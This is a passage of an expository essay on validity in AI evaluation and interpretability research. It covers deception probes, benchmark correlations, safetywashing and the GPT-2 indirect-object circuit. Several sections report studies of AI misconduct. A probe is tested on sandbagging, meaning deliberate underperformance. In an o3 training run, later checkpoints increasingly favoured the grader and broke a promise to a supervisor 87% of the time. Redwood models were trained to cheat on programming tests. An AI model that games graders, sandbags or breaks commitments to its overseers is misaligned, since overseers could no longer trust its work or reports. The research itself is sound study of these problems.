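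Outsiders don't have OpenAI's conversations, but they can use public ones. OpenAI found that predictions from WildChat, a public collection, were within a factor of about three of real rates on average. Rare behaviours are a separate problem, because one that occurs once in 50,000 queries will rarely show up in a test of 900. Anthropic extrapolated from samples of about that size to 90,000 queries, and 86% of its forecasts for dangerous information were within a factor of ten of the true risk. The larger set was also a test, so this result covers extrapolation to many more queries but not to real use.

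### Probes outside their training data

A probe that detects deception in a model's activations would be useful for monitoring only if it worked on kinds of deception absent from its training data. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a probe on role-played deception in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and tested it on three other datasets. They measured its performance by *AUROC*, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, as Needham and colleagues did for recognising tests.

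The role-play probe scored 0.87 and 0.71 on two datasets about insider trading, and 0.61 on *sandbagging*, where a model deliberately underperforms. Probes trained directly on those datasets scored about 0.94 to 0.95 on insider trading and 0.87 on sandbagging. The activations therefore contained the information, but the role-play probe had learned to read the wrong part of them.

Yoo and Skapars split the activations into their 100 main directions of variation and searched for a small set that transferred well. With 8 to 15 directions on average, a probe trained only on role-play scored 0.93 on the harder insider-trading dataset and 0.83 on sandbagging. The search used labelled examples from the new datasets, which a real monitor would not have. When a language model chose the directions using only descriptions of the role-play data, the scores were 0.88 and 0.66. So transfer can improve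 without seeing the new cases, though the gain was small for the least familiar one. These results all come from one layer of one model.

Researchers disagree about what it means when a truthfulness probe fails to transfer to new datasets. In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024), a probe trained on one dataset beat simpler methods on that dataset by nearly 20 percentage points but averaged close to chance on eight others. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that probes transferred between tests of factual recall but not to more specialised subjects, and concluded that models have no universal direction for truth. *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (2025) found that probes predicting whether a model's answer is correct transferred between two mathematics datasets but not reliably from logic puzzles to mathematics.

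*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) gives a reason to doubt the conclusion about universal directions. Its probes for Llama-3.3-70B all scored above 0.95 on the kind of data they were trained on, but one scored only 0.28 on another kind. A score that far below chance means the probe still separated true from false, but with the labels reversed. A single probe trained on all the kinds together did well on each of them, so a general direction can exist even when a probe trained on narrow data does not find it. However, this does not show that the combined probe would work on a new kind of data, because it was trained on examples of every kind it was tested on.

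### Equal accuracy, different measurements

Two probes can be equally accurate on held-out data and still disagree elsewhere. Žliobaitė (2026), in *What Do Learned Models Measure?*, treats this as a separate requirement called *measurement stability*. If several instruments are all acceptable ways of measuring a quantity, they should give nearly the same value for the same observation, in every context where the quantity keeps its meaning:

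value from instrument 1 ≈ value from instrument 2, for every observation and context

Accuracy on a test doesn't guarantee that a result holds beyond it. In an invented example, thermometer A reads 2 degrees too high at 0 °C and 2 degrees too low at 30 °C, and thermometer B does the opposite. They have the same average squared error, but when the temperature rises from 0 to 30 °C, A shows a rise of 26 degrees and B a rise of 34.

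Žliobaitė found this pattern in real data by training two simple models to estimate temperature from partly different sets of air-quality sensors. On data from a later period, the models had comparable errors, their uncertainty estimates were about equally accurate, and added noise affected them similarly. Yet the gap between their temperature estimates changed systematically with the true temperature.

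According to Žliobaitė, nobody can establish stability by examining one model alone. In this case, though, the true temperature was known, so researchers could have plotted each model's errors against it. If the gap between two models varies with temperature, the average error of at least one of them must vary too, and the plots would have shown this. Requiring a comparison between models is more valuable for attributes like deception or reasoning, which have no known true value. Researchers can then only compare instruments with each other, as Regnault did with his thermometers. The paper doesn't specify how much disagreement is too much.

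### When a causal result carries over

Interventions on a model face the same problem as probes. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, argue that findings often fail elsewhere because the evidence answered a different question from the one in the claim. They use a hierarchy from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, which separates three kinds of question, and apply it to refusal:

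- *Association:* do certain activations predict whether the model refuses? A probe can show that they do.
- *Intervention:* does changing those activations change how often it refuses? Patching can show this for the prompts tested, but not for new ways of tricking the model.
- *Counterfactual:* for one harmful request that the model answered, what change would have made it refuse?

Evidence for one kind of claim doesn't establish a claim of the next kind. Rerunning a prompt with one component changed can answer some counterfactual questions, but researchers must still decide what else to hold fixed. The answer also may not hold for untested prompts.

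Causal theory also has conditions for when an effect carries over to a new setting, known as *transportability*. In the simplest case, the researcher measures the effect separately for each kind of prompt and reweights:

effect in the new setting = sum over kinds of prompt of (effect on that kind × its share in the new setting)

Suppose an intervention raises the refusal rate by 40 percentage points for direct requests and 10 for role-play prompts. In a test with 90% direct requests and 10% role-play, the average increase is 37 points. If real use is split evenly between the two, the expected increase is 25 points. This calculation assumes that the effect on each kind of prompt is the same in both settings, and it can't be used to estimate the effect on kinds of prompts that the test left out.

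The data also limit which explanations researchers can tell apart. If every positive review in a dataset is about a film and every negative one is about a restaurant, researchers cannot tell from those reviews alone whether a feature represents sentiment or topic, whatever method they use. The feature may then fail on a negative film review. Joshi and colleagues therefore ask researchers to name the exact quantity they want to know, the interventions that would reveal it, and the rival explanations their evidence cannot distinguish.

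In a pilot survey of 186 claims from 50 papers, about half could be read as stronger than their evidence. The survey's measure of strength relied on verbs such as "encodes", which some researchers may use loosely, so the result is better evidence of unclear wording than of false findings. Other researchers, including Neel Nanda, prefer to judge interpretability by whether it succeeds at well-chosen practical tasks. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on one task is informative about another only if it rules out explanations that would work on the first but fail on the second. Their reply is sound, but their paper does not test whether researchers who follow its advice get findings that transfer better.

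### From one network to many

A claim about a mechanism in one model may also fail in another. In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues found a direction that controls refusal in each of 13 open chat models from several families. They calculated the direction separately for each model, so the existence of such a direction generalised across the models, but one model's direction would not necessarily work in another.

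*A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks* (Bugaud, 2026) proposes a procedure called Predict-Intervene-Validate for testing claims about the mechanisms behind a network's behaviour. The researcher first derives a prediction from the supposed mechanism, registers it in advance, and tests it on networks that were not used to form the idea. The researcher then intervenes at varying strengths, with controls, to check that the mechanism causes the behaviour. Finally, the researcher applies the procedure in a new setting with every adjustable choice frozen, since retuning could make a false claim appear to transfer.

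Bugaud tried this on small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one element at a time. The proposed mechanism was a set of internal dimensions that stay the same whatever the input. Predictions for 300 new networks had an AUROC of 0.97, and interventions disrupted the behaviour in all 393 cases. The frozen procedure also succeeded in all 160 tests at 12.5 times the original scale. Bugaud eliminated 13 of 15 candidate hypotheses using thresholds set in advance, so the procedure can also reject hypotheses.

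No failures in 160 independent tests would put the true failure rate below about 2%, but only for networks of that kind. Language models are much harder to sample because nobody can train 300 versions of a frontier model to test one claim, and the available models often share designs and training data. Ten successes in related models may therefore amount to far fewer than ten independent confirmations.

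## Discriminant validity: telling one attribute from another

A score can generalise to new problems, settings and models and still lack discriminant validity, meaning that it doesn't distinguish the attribute it is named after from other attributes. Suppose a model's maths olympiad score predicts its marks in law, chemistry and French grammar as well as it predicts its marks in algebra. The score isn't specific to mathematics, so "mathematical reasoning" is probably the wrong label for it.

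*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) combines discriminant with convergent validity by asking whether a test correlates with tests of similar phenomena, and only with those. Taken literally, "only" is too strict, because measures of different attributes can correlate, as height and weight do. Researchers therefore compare correlations with one another instead of requiring a test to have zero correlation with tests of other attributes.

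### Two traits and two methods

Every test combines a trait with a method of measuring it, so two scores may correlate because they share the trait, the method or both. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) gave psychologists a way to separate these influences. A researcher measures at least two traits by at least two methods and puts all the correlations in one table.

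In the invented example below, a researcher tests many models on reasoning and factual knowledge, using one multiple-choice test and one written-answer test for each trait. A model grades the written answers. The figures in brackets are the tests' reliabilities.

| | Reasoning, multiple-choice | Reasoning, written | Knowledge, multiple-choice | Knowledge, written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, multiple-choice | (0.80) | | | |
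| Reasoning, written | 0.56 | (0.70) | | |
| Knowledge, multiple-choice | 0.44 | 0.22 | (0.80) | |
| Knowledge, written | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.56 | (0.70) |

Apart from the reliabilities, the highest correlations should be between tests of the same trait by different methods. Here both are 0.56, well above the 0.22 for tests that share neither trait nor method. A stricter requirement is that they exceed the correlations between tests of different traits in the same format. Those are 0.44 and 0.39, so this matrix passes, though not by a wide margin.

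Reasoning and knowledge appear about twice as closely related when the tests have the same format (0.44 and 0.39) as when they don't (0.22). This is a *method effect*. Some models may be good at eliminating wrong options whatever the subject, and some may write in a style that gets higher grades. If tests in the same format correlated at 0.65 and tests of the same trait at only 0.35, the scores would depend more on the format than on the trait. A researcher who had only the two multiple-choice tests could not tell how much the scores depended on the format.

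Random error hides part of the agreement. Dividing by the square root of the product of the reliabilities corrects for it:

0.56 / √(0.7 × 0.8) = 0.75

Without random error, the two reasoning tests would therefore correlate at 0.75. The remaining disagreement must have another source, which in this example is the method. The whole table follows from a simple model in which 75% of the variance in true scores comes from the trait and 25% from the method:

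correlation of true scores = 0.75 × correlation of the traits + 0.25 if the tests have the same method

If reasoning and knowledge themselves correlate at 0.4, the true scores on the two multiple-choice tests correlate at 0.75 × 0.4 + 0.25, or 0.55. The tests' reliability of 0.8 reduces this to the 0.44 in the table. Researchers with real data instead estimate the shares from the matrix, and they usually have to assume that the methods are unrelated to each other and to the traits.

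No formula determines how high the correlation between two supposedly different traits can be. Psychologists often become suspicious when the corrected correlation exceeds 0.85 or 0.9, but these cut-offs are conventions, like the 0.7 cut-off for reliability. In *An Updated Guideline for Assessing Discriminant Validity*, Rönkkö and Cho (2022) prefer to assess how distinct two constructs are rather than give an all-or-nothing verdict.

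### Fifty-six benchmarks

Nobody designed AI benchmarks to fill such a matrix. Their makers chose concepts and formats independently and often defined the concepts loosely. There is also no validated reasoning benchmark to compare a new one with. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) therefore compared groups of benchmarks in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. They labelled each benchmark by what its makers said it measured, giving similar descriptions the same label. This produced four capability labels (reasoning, knowledge, comprehension and summarisation) for 17 benchmarks and seven safety labels for the other 39.

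They ran 53 models on all 56 benchmarks, using up to 1,000 questions from each. They then dropped eight benchmarks. On four, the best model scored hardly higher than the median one. On the other four, the ranking of three models differed from the ranking in HELM, an older large-scale comparison, because the scores depended on whether models used the expected answer format. On one of these, models were told to answer with a single word, but 52 questions needed a two-word answer, and 47 models got all 52 wrong.

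For the remaining 48 benchmarks, the researchers calculated *rank correlations*, which are 1 if two benchmarks put the models in the same order and −1 if they put them in opposite orders. They also analyzed individual answers on the 37 benchmarks that mark each item right or wrong. For each pair of benchmarks, they fitted the Rasch model twice, once with a single ability for each AI model and once with a separate ability for each benchmark. They then used both versions to predict a held-back fifth of the answers. If two abilities predict hardly better than one, there is little reason to use two names for what the benchmarks measure. The table shows the average gain in AUROC on the held-back answers from using two abilities.

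| Pair of benchmarks | Gain from separate abilities |
|---|---|
| Both knowledge | 0.002 |
| Both reasoning | 0.016 |
| One reasoning, one knowledge | 0.011 |
| Same capability label | 0.012 |
| Same safety label | 0.032 |
| Both refusal | 0.021 |
| Both over-refusal | 0.010 |
| One refusal, one over-refusal | 0.062 |

Safety benchmarks with the same label often ranked models differently. On average, their rank correlations were 0.29 lower than those between capability benchmarks with the same label. For refusal, bias and safety detection (recognising unsafe content), many correlations were close to zero or negative. A claim that one model is less biased than another may therefore depend on which bias benchmark the developer chose.

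Capability benchmarks had the opposite problem. Except for summarisation, benchmarks with different capability labels correlated as strongly as those with the same label. Treating abilities as separate helped less for a reasoning test paired with a knowledge test than for two reasoning tests. These scores therefore give little support for claiming that a model is strong in reasoning but weaker in knowledge.

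Benchmarks did distinguish refusal from over-refusal. A model that refuses everything gets a perfect score for refusing harmful requests, so researchers built over-refusal benchmarks to check whether models also refuse harmless ones. The two kinds of benchmark correlated at −0.42 on average, so models that did well on one tended to do badly on the other.

A negative correlation does not prove that there are two attributes, because a single tendency to refuse would also raise one score and lower the other. The Rasch model with one ability cannot represent this, since in that model more ability improves the chance of success on every item. Desai and colleagues reversed the scores of some other benchmarks for this reason. Without the same step here, part of the 0.062 would only reflect the opposite direction of scoring. Whether there are one or two attributes, over-refusal benchmarks are useful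 because they detect models that refuse harmless requests along with harmful ones.

When Desai and colleagues split the models into older and newer groups at October 2024, eight of the nine main results held in both groups. The ninth kept its direction but became too uncertain to count as holding. The gap in agreement between capability and safety benchmarks was 0.21 among the older models and 0.38 among the newer ones.

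### Agreement that comes from the format

Several bias benchmarks give separate scores for race and gender, which is close to Campbell and Fiske's design. If the benchmarks measured racial bias and gender bias as distinct attributes, two gender scores from different benchmarks should agree better than a gender score and a race score from the same benchmark. But Desai and colleagues found that scores from the same benchmark correlated 0.72 higher on average than scores for the same group from different benchmarks.

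They also examined the scoring format of the reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks. They used a regression to predict how strongly two benchmarks correlate from whether they share a concept and whether they share a format. With three formats (multiple choice, free answers matched to a key, and free answers marked by a model), the coefficient was 0.275 for format and 0.138 for concept. With only two formats, marked by a model or not, the format coefficient rose to 0.526 and concept no longer had a positive effect.

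The second regression is weaker evidence than it looks, because every benchmark with a model grader in this group measures refusal, and only one refusal benchmark uses another format. Separating concept from format therefore relies heavily on that one benchmark, a multiple-choice test. It clustered with other multiple-choice tests and not with the other refusal tests, as one would expect from a method effect. Replacing the default grader on four benchmarks hardly changed the results, so a quirk of that grader is unlikely to explain them, but a preference common to all model graders still could.

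A single benchmark can also measure something other than the attribute it is named for. On BBQ, a widely used bias test, a model might read only that Maria and John often go to the gym together and then have to answer who is strong. The right answer is that there is no way to tell. A model may answer "John" because of a stereotype, or because it reasons badly about missing information. BBQ accuracy's correlation with reasoning benchmarks was 0.15 higher than its correlation with other bias benchmarks (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). BBQ accuracy was the only bias result among the benchmarks that Desai and colleagues found in the release documents for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

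The researchers tested BBQ because an earlier study had raised the same suspicion. For DecodingTrust-Fair, in which models predict people's incomes, they found a similar difference of 0.14 in favour of knowledge over bias. But they chose that benchmark after noticing its correlations in the same data, so this result needs confirmation on other models.

### General ability as a rival explanation

The tendency of strong models to do well at everything could explain why reasoning and knowledge are so hard to separate. Statisticians can check this with a *partial correlation*, which estimates how strongly two scores would correlate among models of equal general ability:

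partial correlation = (r_AB − r_AG × r_BG) / √((1 − r_AG²) × (1 − r_BG²))

Here r_AB is the correlation between benchmarks A and B, and r_AG and r_BG are their correlations with general ability. If A and B each correlate at 0.8 with general ability and at 0.64 with each other, the partial correlation is zero, and general ability explains all of their agreement. If they instead correlate at 0.80 with each other, the partial correlation is 0.16/0.36, or about 0.44, so they have something in common besides general ability.

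*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) found that many safety benchmarks correlate highly with general capabilities and with the computing power used in training. A developer could therefore present an ordinary improvement in capability as progress on safety, the practice the title refers to. The paper also warns that a low correlation with capability does not make a safety benchmark good, since a benchmark that produced random numbers would have one too.

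Desai and colleagues found a similar but smaller pattern. Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated slightly more strongly with capability benchmarks than with benchmarks for other safety concepts. The average difference was 0.04, ignoring whether correlations were positive or negative. That direction matters in practice, because stronger models did worse on the privacy and unsafe-behaviour tests. In one of these tests, WMDP, knowledge relevant to biological, chemical and cyber attacks counts as a hazard, so a model that knows more science will tend to look less safe.

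Desai and colleagues acknowledge that the analysis did not adjust for general ability. They suggest removing the main dimension along which all the benchmarks vary together and repeating the comparison. Reasoning and knowledge might then separate. Whether this adjustment is appropriate depends on the claim. A claim that a model is especially good at reasoning needs evidence that holds after the adjustment, but someone who only wants to know whether a model can reason should not subtract general ability if reasoning is a large part of it.

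Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, tried to control for one source of general ability, the number of parameters in a model. Kearns used scores for 4,395 models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult language and logic problems. The average rank correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48 after Kearns removed the part of each score that size predicted. Size therefore explains some of the agreement between tasks, but much of it remains, perhaps because models of equal size differ in the quality of their training. Some of the remaining agreement may also be a method effect, because all 19 tasks are multiple-choice.

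Kearns then used *factor analysis*, which treats each score as a weighted sum of a few hidden abilities plus error. In a standard model, one dominant factor accounted for 72% of the variance that the tasks had in common. Size explained about 47% of the variation in this factor. Kearns concluded that the factor was mainly a stand-in for size and proposed a model in which size influences several abilities, which then influence the scores. The two largest factors in that model accounted for 41% and 36% of the common variance.

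Kearns attributes this more even split to the inclusion of size, but the dominant factor seems to have disappeared because the new model also converted the scores to a scale that allows for guessing and ceiling effects. When Kearns made only this conversion and left size out, the two largest factors accounted for 41% and 37%, practically the same. Kearns's model also predicted scores on unseen tasks somewhat better than an existing method, with an average squared error of 1.16 against 1.47, but the difference was far from statistically significant (p = 0.64).

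### A test against a named rival

Factor analysis needs many models and many tests, and the researcher still has to decide what each factor means. Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, asks only whether a single algorithm predicts the outcome it should better than it predicts an outcome it should not. For example, a university might want an algorithm to predict whether applicants will succeed, and would worry if it had learned to predict their gender or race.

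Nobody can observe "would succeed" directly, so the researcher chooses one or more acceptable substitutes, such as grades or employment after graduation. The algorithm passes if its average prediction error, or *loss*, is larger for the forbidden attribute than for every substitute:

expected loss on the forbidden attribute > expected loss on each acceptable outcome

Before comparing the losses, the researcher recalibrates the predictions separately for each outcome. Otherwise, a rare outcome could look easy to predict just because "no" is nearly always right. The statistical test starts from the assumption that the algorithm fails, and the algorithm passes only if the data are strong evidence against that assumption.

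In Coston's admissions example, the test established discriminant validity for gender but not for race. The result for race is inconclusive because a sound algorithm can also fail the test when the data are weak. Passing is also limited evidence, because an algorithm could predict gender quite well and still pass if it predicted grades even better.

Coston points out that comparing correlations offers no principled threshold. This test supplies one, but it requires someone to name the rival attribute in advance and collect labels for it. The same approach would suit a probe for deception that might instead be detecting fiction. A researcher could check whether the probe predicts deception better than it predicts fiction, using texts in which the two do not always occur together.

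### Separating two motives by experiment

Some attributes occur together so consistently that a table of correlations cannot separate them. During training, for example, an automatic *grader* scores a model's outputs to reward the behaviour its developers want. A model that tries to do what its developers intend and a model that tries to get high scores from the grader will act alike unless the grader rewards something the developers did not intend.

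Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, created such conflicts in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They trained models further on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, that described what different parties prefer. The documents never showed a model acting on these preferences, so the models could not copy the behaviour. The researchers did not put the preferences in the prompt because a capable model might disbelieve them or recognise a test.

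Changing one belief at a time did not reveal whom a model was trying to please. One model, which the researchers had trained to please OpenAI's leadership, read documents in which European law required a certain coding style. It inferred that the leadership must want to follow the law and adopted the style. Its behaviour changed by about the same amount whichever party the documents described.

The solution was to give two parties opposite preferences. One copy of a model learns that the grader prefers single quotation marks in code and users prefer double ones, and a second copy learns the reverse. The measure is the difference in behaviour:

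gap = rate of single quotes when the grader prefers them and users do not − rate when users prefer them and the grader does not

A positive gap means the model agrees with the grader, and a negative gap means it agrees with users. For most comparisons, the researchers used log-odds instead of rates to avoid floor and ceiling effects.

As a positive control, they first checked the method on three models, which they had trained to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership respectively. On short programming tasks, the gap always favoured the party that the model was trained to please. On three other sets of tasks, the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training, since the original model already favoured the grader, but it shows that the method can miss a preference.

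Højmark and colleagues then tested four versions of OpenAI's o3 from successive stages of a training run that included no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in favour of the grader grew over the run, whether the grader was set against users, the leadership or European law. Gaps between parties other than the grader changed much less. If later versions had merely become more responsive to documents of any kind, those gaps should have grown too.

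The largest effect involved honesty. A model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but it could complete its task only by breaking the promise. The late version broke the promise 87% of the time after learning that the grader rewards finished tasks and the leadership wants honesty, and 9% of the time after learning the reverse. A model that followed the leadership would have shown the opposite pattern. For an early version the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points.

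The early figures are harder to interpret because both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking well below its original rate, probably by drawing attention to honesty. One set could also favour its party by being more believable, though this would not easily explain why the gap grew while the documents stayed the same. The trend comes from a single training run, and most of the tasks were short. Finding no gap would also be ambiguous, since the documents may not have changed the model's beliefs.

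Two more models came from Redwood Research, whose training had taught them to cheat on programming tests. On short tasks, the average gap in favour of the grader rose from 33 points in the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 in its cheating version, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. Redwood separately had the impression that the training had affected gpt-oss-120b more deeply, and this agreement between two methods is a small piece of convergent evidence.

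### A matrix for circuits

Campbell and Fiske's design also suits interpretability, with behaviours replacing traits and discovery methods replacing test formats. A researcher would use several methods to search for the circuit behind each of several behaviours, such as choosing the right name in a story or completing a sentence with a later year. Each cell of the matrix would hold the overlap between two circuits, measured for example by the Jaccard index, and the diagonal would show how well each method reproduces its own circuit on fresh data.

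Suppose the circuits that two methods find for choosing names overlap at 0.6, while the circuits that one method finds for names and for years overlap at 0.2. The circuits seem to be specific to the behaviours. If the two numbers were swapped, each method would probably be selecting the same highly active components whatever the task. The matrix also needs a chance baseline, because large circuits overlap by chance. Two random selections of 1,000 connections out of 10,000 overlap at about 0.05 on average.

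Researchers have reported parts of such a matrix. The two circuits that Méloux and colleagues found for the year task in Llama had an overlap of only 0.09, even though the methods were variants of one approach. In 2023 Jack Merullo and colleagues compared circuits for different tasks in GPT-2 Medium and found that two of them shared about 78% of their attention heads. They interpreted this as real reuse because the heads seemed to serve similar functions in both tasks. High overlap between behaviours is therefore not always a method effect.

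MIB, a 2025 benchmark by Aaron Mueller and colleagues, applies several circuit discovery methods to several tasks, but it scores how well each circuit reproduces the model's behaviour rather than how much the circuits overlap. Circuit studies do not routinely report a complete matrix of overlaps, and it is unclear whether anyone has published one.

Directions and distances in activation space need the same kind of check. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *The Proxy Presumption*, criticise studies that turn texts into vectors and interpret the distance between two vectors as novelty or creativity. Even in the ideal case, where separate parts of the vector hold the construct and everything else, the squared distance adds them up:

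squared distance = squared difference in the construct + squared difference in topic, style and so on

If two papers differ by 1 unit in novelty and 3 in topic, topic accounts for 90% of the squared distance between them. One proposed correction is to rewrite each text to remove the novelty but keep the topic, then subtract the rewritten version's score from the original's, which works only if the rewriting changes nothing else.

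### Scores whose parts need not agree

All these comparisons assume that tests of one attribute should correlate, but some useful scores combine parts that need not. Doctors assess newborn babies with the Apgar score, which gives 0 to 2 points each for heart rate, breathing, muscle tone, reflexes and skin colour. These parts define the baby's condition, whereas answers to reasoning problems are supposed to be effects of a single ability. Kenneth Bollen and Richard Lennox explained in 1991 that the parts of such a *composite* can be unrelated without making the measurement faulty. Removing a part because it correlates poorly with the rest would change what the score means.

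Desai and colleagues mention the Apgar score as an exception to their assumptions, and they don't treat weak correlations between safety benchmarks as proof of bad design. A safe model should protect private information and refuse to help with weapons, but there is no reason to expect a model that does one to do the other. Labels such as "bias" may also cover several separate problems. If so, a single bias score is a composite, and its makers should say what it includes and why each part has its weight.

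The objection does not apply to a benchmark whose makers claim to measure one underlying ability, because that claim implies that the parts should agree. Even when the parts need not agree, two benchmarks that claim to measure the same composite should agree on the total, just as two doctors should give a baby similar Apgar scores. A composite also needs evidence that its total is useful, for example that it predicts harm in real use better than general ability does.

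## Applying all the criteria to one claim

Most real claims meet some of the six requirements and miss others. One of the most closely studied examples is a claim about a circuit in GPT-2 Small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. The model is tiny by current standards, with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, but the claim is a useful historical case because researchers have had years to test it.

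### The task and the circuit

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "After Mary and John arrived at the park, John gave a ball to". The natural next word is "Mary", the indirect object, so researchers call the task indirect object identification. They built the sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects.

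A language model gives every possible next token a score, called its *logit*. The difference between two logits is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the tokens' probabilities. On average, the right name's logit was 3.56 higher than the other name's, which makes the right name about 35 times as probable. The right name had the higher logit in 99.3% of sentences. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of only about 80% for the model, presumably because the right name must then be more probable than every other word too. The claim about the circuit concerns only the choice between the two names.

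Wang and colleagues proposed that the model finds the names, discards any name that occurs twice, and outputs the remaining name. *Duplicate token heads* detect at the second "John" that the name has appeared before. *S-inhibition heads* (S stands for the subject, John) use this signal to reduce later heads' attention to "John". *Name mover heads* then attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output. These three groups contain 10 of the circuit's 26 heads. Of the other 16, six detect the repetition by a second route, eight *backup name movers* take over if the name movers stop working, and two *negative name movers* make the right name less likely.

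To test the circuit, the researchers kept these 26 heads running, each only at the word where it is supposed to act. They replaced the output of every other head with its average over sentences with three unrelated names, where no name repeats and there is no right answer. The logit difference fell from 3.56 to 3.10, so the circuit kept 87% of it.

The model's other main components, layers called MLPs that process each position separately, stayed intact. When the researchers ablated every MLP after the first layer, the model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one. These heads therefore achieved the 87% with the help of all the MLPs.

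### What does 87% amount to?

Nobody knows the true circuit in GPT-2 Small, so there was no reference for *calibrating* the score. Scores can also exceed 100%. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports 348% for a circuit in one model and 7% for a circuit in another.

A positive control is possible in models built to follow a known program. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, used two tiny transformers with compiler-written weights. One computes the fraction of characters so far that are the letter x. One of its connections carries only positional information, which is the same for every input. Setting that connection to zero destroys the information, so the connection seems to belong to the circuit, but replacing its value with one from another input changes nothing,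 so by that test it does not belong.

Three circuit discovery methods seemed to make mistakes when earlier researchers judged them against the zero-ablation answer, but the methods used replacement values instead of zeros. All three were perfect when judged against the answer based on those replacement values. For the indirect-object circuit, the missing experiment is to build a small model with a known name-copying mechanism. Researchers could then measure the true circuit's score and how far it falls when they leave out a few heads.

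The paper gives no confidence interval for the 87%, so the figure's *reliability* is unknown. Miller and colleagues found that the score varies widely between sentences. The middle half spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few scores reached tens of thousands of percent, probably because the formula divides by the model's own logit difference, which can be close to zero. The average over many sentences could still be quite precise, and resampling the sentences would measure that precision with little computation.

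It is harder to say whether another team would find the same 26 heads. Wang and colleagues chose the eight backup heads with a cut-off that they call arbitrary, and report that the exact choice hardly affects the circuit's behaviour. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* applies formal tests to several published circuits. In two of them, removing 20% of the connections made little difference. The boundary of a circuit therefore appears to be partly a matter of convention.

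Méloux and colleagues tried seven variants of automatic discovery on this task in a version of Llama 3.2 1B. The resulting circuits had 3 to 12 connections, and some barely overlapped. But they failed to reproduce the model's answer for 69 to 82% of the sentences, so their instability is weak evidence against a hand-built circuit that works much better. In a fairer test, several teams would look for the circuit independently, each with its own sentences.

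As a baseline, Wang and colleagues used a simpler circuit of 13 heads, which left out the backup name movers, the negative name movers and a few other heads. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, while the 26-head circuit's differed by 0.46, so the smaller circuit did better on the headline measure.

The researchers preferred the larger circuit because a circuit should also behave like the model when parts of both are removed. Knocking out the three name movers lowers the full model's logit difference by only 5%, because the backup heads take over. A circuit without backup heads cannot reproduce this. The larger circuit did much better when the researchers removed random heads or whole groups from both the circuit and the model. But when they searched for the most damaging combinations, the larger circuit differed from the model by up to 3.09, and the smaller one did about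 as badly. So some of the mechanism must lie outside the larger circuit's 26 heads.

The paper does not compare the circuit with random sets of 26 heads. Such sets might keep some of the logit difference because every MLP is left intact, so the zero point of the scale is uncertain. Scoring a few hundred random sets in the same way would settle this. The evidence for the name movers' individual role is stronger. When the researchers simulated a name mover attending to a name, that name was among its five strongest outputs more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

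### How the score depends on the ablation

An ablation can do damage unrelated to the component's role, so the choice of ablation is a possible *confound*. Miller and colleagues kept the circuit the same and changed only how they tested it.

| Change in the test | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Ablate connections between components instead of whole heads | Much higher |
| Use values from single sentences with unrelated names instead of an average | Lower, though not significantly so when ablating connections |
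| Ablate the excluded heads and connections only, ignoring which word each head acts on | Lower |
| Average over more sentences with unrelated names | Higher |
| Calculate a percentage for each sentence and then average, instead of averaging first | Much higher |
| Use only sentences that name the giver first ("When John and Mary ...") | Higher than with the other order |

Some versions gave scores above 100% and others below 0%. The original claim names specific connections at specific words, so ablating connections at those words matches it best. The median score with that method was well over 100%, which means the circuit produced a stronger preference for the right name than the full model does, presumably because the excluded parts include some that work against the answer. Had Wang and colleagues seen this result, they might have been less confident in the circuit or included different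 connections.

No single ablation method is correct for every purpose. Averaging over similar sentences preserves the information that a name should come next, so it tests only how the model chooses between names. Zero ablation removes that information too, so it also tests how the model works out that a name should come next. Miller and colleagues conclude that a task is not fully defined until the researcher specifies the ablation. They also found that seven earlier studies had used seven different procedures. Reports of the 87% should therefore always state the ablation method, and preferably include the scores from other reasonable methods.

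The paper's best causal evidence does not depend on the 87%. The S-inhibition heads seem to carry two signals about the repeated name: where it first appeared and which name it is. Wang and colleagues patched in these heads' outputs from sentences in which one or both signals pointed to the wrong name. The results roughly fit a simple sum:

logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position signal + 0.99 × name signal

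Each signal is 1 if it is correct and −1 if it is reversed, and the name signal is 0 if it comes from an unrelated name. Reversing both signals should give −3.30. The measured value was −3.16, compared with 3.55 before patching, so the model's output now favored "John" about as strongly as it had favored "Mary". The average error was around 7% of the original difference, although the researchers chose the two coefficients to fit these same measurements. Patches can activate pathways that are normally dormant, but it would be quite a coincidence if such a pathway reversed the answer this closely.

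### Beyond the templates

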